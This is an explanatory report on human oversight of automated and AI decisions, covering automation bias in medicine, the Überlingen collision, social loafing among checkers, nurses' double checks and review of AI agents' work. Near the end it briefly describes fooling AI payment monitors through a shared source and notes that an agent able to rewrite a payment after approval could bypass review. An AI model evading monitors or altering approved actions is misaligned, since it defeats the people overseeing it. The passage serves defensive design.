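### Errors of omission and commission

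Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine gives no warning (errors of omission) and to follow its advice when it is wrong (errors of commission). In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on health care. In most of it, computer advice improved performance overall, but they warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors such advice can introduce.

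Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one clearly unsafe prescription. For some patients the software gave no alerts, and for others it correctly flagged the unsafe prescription. For the rest it missed the unsafe prescription and flagged a safe one.

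| Alerts | Students who missed the unsafe prescription | Students who withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but wrong alerts left the students much worse off than no alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

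When the software missed the unsafe prescription, the students' miss rate rose from 49% to 78%, 57% of the way to 100%. That is slightly above the "high" level of dependence in THERP. The false alert may explain part of the rise, because students who had dealt with one apparent problem may have stopped looking for another.

Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a clear difference. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research that found people deferred more when advice was harder to verify. In the prescribing experiment, every answer was in the same reference, so even the complicated cases may have been fairly easy to verify.

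Designers can partly choose which errors a reviewer faces, because a more sensitive alarm misses less but gives more false alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a simulated aircraft while watching for collision risks. The alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alerts among 80 aircraft in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alerts in another. The pilots complied less readily with the second alarm but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. An alarm that errs towards false alerts may therefore be easier to check, as long as people don't start ignoring it.

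### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

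Training in the use of AI does not stop reviewers from deferring to its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

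Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations included errors named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. But half of the first group's recommendations were sound. If the errors did no harm in the cases with sound recommendations, these physicians were right in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none.

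*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* included unaided answers from people reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after they saw incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

Explaining the machine's answer seems to do little to protect reviewers from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. The clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

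A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light is a second automatic check, and the trial doesn't separate its effect from that of the accuracy figure.

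In these trials the machine was wrong in about a third to a half of cases. A more reliable machine gives people far fewer chances to follow bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with an AI model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Harm was rare mostly because the model made few errors. The 12 observations were 0.2% of the total, but equivalent to 10% of the model's errors.

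In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They changed their judgement to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 correct ones wrong.

### A dermatology study as a test of reviewers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate how well physicians would have worked as reviewers. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

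That is a clear gain for the physicians. But the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done better than the physicians did with its help. The table sorts the decisions by whether the system was right and whether the physician's final answer was right.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
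| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

As reviewers, the physicians would have caught 34% of the machine's errors (31 of 92) and wrongly overruled about 10% of its correct answers. If a wrong override does as much harm as a machine error, this review causes more than twice the harm it prevents, because it removes 31 errors and adds 67.

The catch rate is low for two reasons, which contribute about equally. On their own, the physicians answered 71% of all the questions correctly but only 52% of those the system got wrong, because many of the same questions were hard for both the physicians and the system. Seeing the system's wrong answer then lowered that share to 34%.

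At this second step, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when none did. It is useful for reviewers to check sources, but the machine chose these sources, so they are not independent evidence.

In the running example, the better checker catches 90% of errors when working independently. After seeing the machine's wrong answer, the dermatologists kept 65% of their independent catch rate and the medical students kept 44%. Similar deference would lower the checker's catch rate to between 39% and 58% and raise total harm from 60 per million decisions to between 92 and 111. If deference also reduced wrong overrides by the same proportion, total harm would be between 74 and 83 per million.

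### The collision over Überlingen

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. The best-known example is the midair collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at the same height. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and the visual warning that should have alerted him was off for maintenance. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend.

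Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Seven seconds after the controller began his instruction, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. One of the Russian pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew kept descending, and the controller, who could not see what TCAS had advised, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people.

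The German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They also criticised the international rules on using TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew had seconds to choose between a machine and a person who normally had authority over them, so it is hard to call their choice careless. The international rules later made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

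TCAS had better information than the controller about the last few seconds before the collision, and it had coordinated its advice to the two aircraft. It was more dangerous for one crew to overrule that advice than for both to ignore it, because the other crew was still following it. Where a machine's decisions depend on each other like this, a rule that the human always has the final say can be unsafe. It is better to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, based on whether the human or the machine will have better information at that moment.

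### Whether people and machines do better together

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments on automated aids that diagnose problems or warn of them. When an aid's reliability fell below about 70%, people did worse with it than without it. Wickens and Colcombe put this threshold at around 75% and note that people may continue to depend on an aid that falls below it.

A highly reliable machine is far above either figure, but the crossover compares people who have an aid with people who don't. An organisation that already has a good machine needs to know whether the machine does better with a reviewer or alone. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people with a highly reliable aid usually do better than people without one, but worse than they would if they always followed the aid.

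*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) provides some of the clearest evidence that people sometimes wrongly overrule a reliable machine. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. They could use an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether they had been correct. In the first experiment, they were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

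The participants could in theory have beaten the aid. If a person and an aid judge independently, with sensitivities d₁ and d₂, the best combination of their judgements has a sensitivity of √(d₁² + d₂²). The participants' sensitivity was about 2 and the aid's was 3, so the best combination would have been about 3.6, or roughly 96% correct. They would have had to give more weight to whichever judgement was more certain to achieve this. The aid displayed the strength of its evidence for each image, but participants did no better with that information than without it. Awarding points for correct answers in another experiment also made little difference. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an abstract on similar experiments, people combined their judgement with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

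Professionals can have the same problem. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those results too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that radiologists treated the AI's signal as independent of their own. This is a mistake when both signals come from the same image, because their agreement then deserves less confidence than agreement between two separate observations.

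*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

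One set of experiments shows the difference, using the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, adding a reviewer to a highly reliable machine is less likely to help, since the machine will usually be the better of the two.

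Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since automated their analysis and applied it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the results varied widely. In most of these experiments, people were using AI to help them do a task well, which is slightly different from checking an AI's finished decisions.

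Trials with physicians had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared using AI as a first opinion with using it as a second. According to *AI Consilium*, both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone.

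One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself, they did better with it than without it, so they were doing more than copying its answers. But they could discuss the problem with the model, which a reviewer who can only approve or reject usually cannot do. GPT-4o was also far less capable than the models available when the paper came out, and a stronger model would leave people less to add.

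### When an override helps

The break-even condition for a whole check also gives a rule for single cases. A reviewer should overrule the machine only if the odds that it is wrong are greater than h, the relative harm of a wrong override. In the running example, h is 0.5, so the odds must be greater than 1 to 2. Before the reviewer looks at a case, the odds are 1 to 9,999, so the reviewer needs evidence about 5,000 times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right.

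A reviewer's own opinion seldom comes close to that. Suppose a reviewer is right 84% of the time, like the participants who judged coloured dots, and overrules the example's machine whenever they disagree with it. If their mistakes are independent of the machine's, they will correct 84 of its 100 errors per million decisions and overturn about 160,000 correct decisions. They are only about five times as likely to disagree when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

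Information that the machine lacks can be strong enough to justify overruling it. If a loan applicant's supposed employer tells the bank that the applicant never worked there, the loan officer has good reason to overrule a favourable credit score, however reliable the scoring system is. A feeling that the income looks high for the job is a much weaker reason, especially if the system has already taken the job into account. An organisation can ask reviewers to record any information they had that the machine lacked, and later compare how often overrides with and without such information turned out to be right.

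Another option is to divide the cases between the person and the machine. In the study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its results only when they were unsure. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

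### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting it. A person who reviews the finished work often did not watch the agent produce it and could not easily have produced it themselves.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake and when the AI had repeatedly done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some checked less deliberately, while others noticed they were doing so only after something had gone wrong.

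The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

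Few of them had simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

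Participants examined a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. Two more fixes came about in other ways, one from a general check and one from reading the code. Participants failed far more often in choosing what to examine than at any later step. A reviewer with a list of the requirements that the automatic tests do not cover would have a better chance of choosing a relevant risk.

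Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents did not help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If one success is enough to make people less careful, thousands of successes from a reliable agent are likely to make them even less careful.

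### Why a high approval rate proves little

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to approving commands without examining them. An approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether someone is really reviewing requests. If 5% of an agent's requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of all requests, and so does someone who rejects 5% at random.

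The rate is even less informative when the machine is very reliable, because a good checker will rarely overrule it. A lower rate can even be a bad sign, since the checker may be overruling correct answers. In 67 cases, the AI system was right and the dermatologists' final answer was wrong. People also refuse agents' requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having changed their minds about what they want.

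An approval rate is more useful when an independent audit has established what share of requests are harmful. If 5% are harmful and users approve 99% of all requests, they must approve at least four-fifths of the harmful ones. But if only 1 in 10,000 is harmful and users approve 99.9%, their refusals could include every harmful request or none.

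## Decide how many people should check

Adding a second checker should, in theory, help a lot when one person misses too many of a machine's errors. If independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, two together miss only 1% and three only 0.1%. Engineers use the same arithmetic when they give a car two separate brake circuits.

Unlike brake circuits, two people who share a job usually know it, and each may make less effort because the other is there. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. One explanation is that people work hard at a shared task only if they expect their own effort to matter. One diligent person can often check a machine well enough alone, so someone with a partner has some reason to think their own check is unnecessary.

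### Whether more guards make a site safer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. An extra component can fail in a way that disables all the others, as when one aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the rest. Similarly, an extra guard could be a traitor who defeats the protection the others provide. Guards may also do less because they expect the others to do the work.

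Sagan also worried that managers take more risks when they think they have a backup, and he blamed this for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that a joint in the rocket had a second seal. They did not consider that the cold could weaken both seals. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's engineering culture.

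Sagan illustrated the effect of guards leaving the work to each other by supposing that a single guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional loss is more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently do not find them useless. The table shows the chance that at least one guard is effective under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's.

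| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions, but the value of a third or fourth depends heavily on which assumption is right. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on this, and that adding guards could even make each one more reliable. For example, guards who expect attackers to overwhelm them may run away, and a larger force might give them the confidence to stay. He suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

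In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's ideas and found that adding guards could reduce security because some might be traitors. Loafing mostly wasted effort, but it also made the problem of traitors worse. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so experiments with real people are better evidence about loafing.

### Pairs who checked less

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how often people checked an automated system when working alone and with a partner. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, worked in a 48-minute simulation of a chemical plant's control room. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and opened and closed valves to change the coolant, while the system diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. Participants could check each of its 144 diagnoses by clicking to reveal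 two readings. They believed the system was reliable but imperfect, although it never actually failed.

Some participants worked alone. The others each met a partner, who sat next to them behind a partition. The researchers told each pair that they shared responsibility for the automation and that only the team's result would count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses (78%), while people working with a partner each checked an average of 85 (59%). Between them, the two partners checked an average of 125 different diagnoses (87%). Two people working independently would have covered about 137 (95%) if each had checked as many as the people working alone.

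Two independent people who each checked 59% of the diagnoses would together have covered about 120, slightly fewer than the real pairs did. The pairs therefore fell short because each member checked less, not because both kept checking the same diagnoses. Their advantage over one person was largest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone gradually checked a little more, while people with partners checked a little less.

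Overall, pairs covered 13 more diagnoses than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published statistics are consistent with anything from 6 fewer to 31 more, which includes the gain of 25 expected from two independent people. If the groups were equal in size, there were only nine pairs. The experiment is good evidence that people check less when they have a partner, but it could easily have missed a real benefit from pairing. There were also no errors to catch, so the experiment counted checks instead.

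*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two similar experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. This is the expected result for good checkers. If someone who catches 90% of failures alone catches 25% fewer with a partner, their catch rate falls to 67.5%, and two such people together catch 89% if their misses are independent. Weaker checkers would still gain something, because with the same 25% drop, two people who each catch 50% alone would catch 61% together.

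When participants in those experiments expected feedback on their own performance as well as the team's, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs then had an advantage. An organisation can easily copy this by recording who checked what and telling each person how they did. The effect may not last in a job where errors are so rare that there is seldom anything to report.

Working in a crew may not protect people from automation bias either. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000) in which two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Skitka and colleagues did not record how much each person monitored, so their results cannot show whether the crews were loafing or the machine misled both members in the same way.

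### Double checks in hospitals and cockpits

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The second nurse is mainly checking a colleague's work rather than a machine's, but the practice shows what can happen to a two-person rule after decades of routine use.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed one for more than 90% of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the expected dose.

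The odds of an error were 11% lower for doses with the required double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The usual kind of check may therefore have had a modest benefit or none. The study included too few independent checks to show much about their effect.

When a double check was optional, nurses did one for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps nurses take a second check more seriously when they have asked for it. Or perhaps more careful nurses asked for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway.

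Required checks can lose their independence in practice. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's wards, describes nurses sharing information during checks to meet a rule that two of them must sign. There were too few people and too little time for separate checks, and the medicines were often familiar. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". People who review a reliable machine could easily reason the same way.

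*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses also skipped checks because of interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Reminders, training and barcode systems increased the number of checks, although the evidence was limited. Two signatures are weak evidence that two people looked, and Zhao and colleagues caution that researchers often count a documented second check as compliance without asking whether it was independent.

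*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors. Simulations give more support for double checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that nurses working in pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone, but still missed many.

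A larger simulation, published in 2026, tested independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Single nurses caught 66% of the errors that researchers had hidden among the medicines, and pairs caught 78%. If the second nurse had been fully independent and as good as the first, pairs would have caught 89%, so they achieved about half of the possible gain.

The benefit came entirely from experienced nurses, who caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were fully independent. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses also did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, which is consistent with social loafing.

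Johanna Westbrook, who led this simulation and the observational study, wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double checks. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) estimates that second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day at one children's hospital. Nurses told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards. Looking for a second nurse can delay urgent treatment and interrupt other work, so a second check can cause harm even when nobody overrules a correct dose.

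Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and more than 4,000 patients, deaths, length of stay and reported errors did not increase. This is reassuring, but removing a check could cause errors and also leave more of them unnoticed, and so unreported. British researchers began a five-year programme in January 2025 that includes a trial of reducing double checks on wards, which should provide better evidence.

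Airlines depend on a similar arrangement, with one pilot flying and the other monitoring. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, observed crews and concluded that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume. They describe a captain who glances over a familiar panel, with its switches in their usual positions, and answers "Set" when the first officer reads the first checklist item. If the first officer accepts the answer without looking, only one pilot has checked the panel.

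Even so, besides catching errors, a second pilot shares the work and can land the aircraft if the first falls ill. A second reviewer of loan decisions rarely offers any comparable benefit, so the case for adding one depends almost entirely on the errors they catch.

### Replacing one of two radiologists

In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this arrangement or one in which an AI system does part of the second reader's job (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

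In the AI group, the system scored each examination for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the higher-risk ones. The system also helped find suspicious features, but the radiologists still decided whether to recall the patient.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two radiologists. The other cancers were found between screenings, at rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with two radiologists. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed. About 1.5% of women without cancer had false alarms in each group.

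The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients. Those percentages correspond to about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without it, and about 82 and 93 that appeared between screenings, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening with AI therefore found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Since the women were assigned at random, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

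The reduction in work is clearer. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, from an interim analysis published in 2023. If each examination was normally read twice, this means about 1.1 human readings per examination with AI, so the great majority had only one human reader.

This trial is strong evidence that an organisation with two human checkers can sometimes replace one of them with a machine and lose nothing. The radiologists may have done better partly because the AI could detect different things from a second person, and partly because two people still read the riskiest cases. They may even have read more carefully when they knew no colleague would read the scan after them. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it changed all these factors at once.

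The trial also cannot show what the remaining radiologist contributes, because it had no group in which the AI made the decisions alone. It had no group with two radiologists and AI for every examination either, so a second reader might still have found more cancers. For an organisation whose machine already decides alone and is rarely wrong, the trial supports using people selectively, but it does not settle whether to use anyone at all.

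### Who can overrule the machine

Two checkers will sometimes disagree, and the organisation has to decide what happens when they do. In the running example, the machine makes 100 errors per million decisions. The better checker catches 90 of them but also makes about 100 wrong overrides. If each wrong override counts as half a harm, these and the 10 missed errors add up to a total of 60.

Suppose a second, equally good and fully independent person also reviews every decision, and either person can overrule the machine. An EU rule works this way for some biometric identifications, which two people must confirm. Together the two checkers miss only one error but make about 200 wrong overrides, so total harm rises to 101, slightly more than with no checker at all. The second person catches 9 more errors and adds 100 wrong overrides, which is worthwhile only if a wrong override does less than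 about a tenth as much harm as a machine error.

The result is much better if an override needs both people's agreement. The second person then reviews only the roughly 190 decisions that the first wants to overrule, instead of a million. Suppose the second person confirms 90% of the correct overrides but also confirms half of the wrong ones, because the same cases can mislead both people. The pair then misses 19 errors and makes 50 wrong overrides, which together cause 44 harms.

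Requiring agreement takes time, so it would be dangerous in a car but suits decisions that can wait. It is also a poor choice when a wrong override would do almost no harm. On a ship like the Royal Majesty, any officer who doubts the GPS should be able to have the crew compare it with another instrument without first persuading a colleague.

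## Arrange the work so that attention lasts

Adding checkers helps little if they all stop paying attention, so changing the work itself is often better. The first and most important choice is whether anyone needs to watch the machine at all. If people are needed, the designer can decide which cases to send them, how to arrange their work and how to train them.

### Remove the need for watching

With an alarm, a person can stand by instead of watching constantly. But an alarm works only for failures that engineers foresaw, and only if it sounds where the person is and leaves enough time to act. Each of the Royal Majesty's alarms did not meet one of these conditions, so alarms also need regular testing.

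An automatic safe stop removes the need for a fast human response. It suits machines that can stop safely, such as a parcel sorter or a slow vehicle, but not an aircraft in flight. Its main drawback is false stops, which tempt organisations to weaken it, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay. Restarting also needs planning, because several Tesla robotaxis stopped safely and then crashed while a remote operator was driving them.

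A second machine can do the checking if it uses different evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents working on tasks with many steps. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In the opinion of the AI model that annotated the runs, an independent AI judge reading that evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and a human reviewer in 33%. Nobody reran the tasks with these checks in place.

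A second machine that reads the same evidence as the first will probably miss many of the same errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted the monitors' votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. In the harm formula, that is about an eighth as many wrong overrides.

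Detecting an error is also not enough to correct it. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next step but kept the false belief behind it. The sample included only failed runs, so it can't show how often a warning leads to a correction.

If an action can wait, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database, the system can hold it in a queue until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer then has minutes or hours instead of seconds. Holding an action is safer than planning to undo it, because restoring an agent to an earlier state does not bring back money it has sent, and researchers have shown restored agents paying twice. The system must also release exactly what the reviewer approved, because an agent that can rewrite a payment after approval can bypass the review. Holding actions delays the work,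 and reviewers may hurry to clear the queue.

### Send people only the doubtful cases

In *confidence-based routing*, the machine attaches a confidence level to each answer. Answers above a threshold take effect immediately, and the rest go to a person. If the machine handles a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and people get a share r of the others right, the overall accuracy is:

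ca + (1 − c)r

Under the ideal rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), each case goes to a person if they are more likely than the machine to be right. If the machine is 80% sure of a verdict and a clinician is right in 85% of such cases, the clinician should decide. If the machine makes the best possible use of its data, a person can do better only by knowing something that isn't in the data.

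In the clinical audit, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% to reach the same target, although their accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Chatrath and colleagues, whose method Wang and colleagues cite, measured how well each system's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 60%, while chance would give 50%. The verdicts accepted without review were therefore right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

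Across the 16 systems in that study, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence identified errors, so a buyer has to test both. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output included only five confidence levels, and none was usable as a threshold, so the system qualified only when every case went to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians' review would produce the right verdict 90% of the time, so no threshold could raise overall accuracy above 90%. Even a target of 85% required people to review more than 90% of the cases. This limit is much more serious for a very reliable machine. If people are right 90% of the time, they should take over only the cases in which the machine is right less often than that, and a machine with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may have very few such cases.

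Routing can still find a large share of the errors. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. Without the 20% of answers in which it was least confident, the error rate was 2.6%, so that 20% contained about 72% of the errors.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sent 27.7% of its cases to review, including about 861 of its 1,425 errors. The researchers assumed, for illustration, that reviewers would correct 70% of the errors they received. That would leave 822 errors, more than two-thirds of which no reviewer would have seen.

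### Errors the machine makes confidently

Routing works only if the machine's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and often there is no reason for it to be. A loan system that receives a forged payslip may calculate the score correctly and report the same confidence as it would with a real one.

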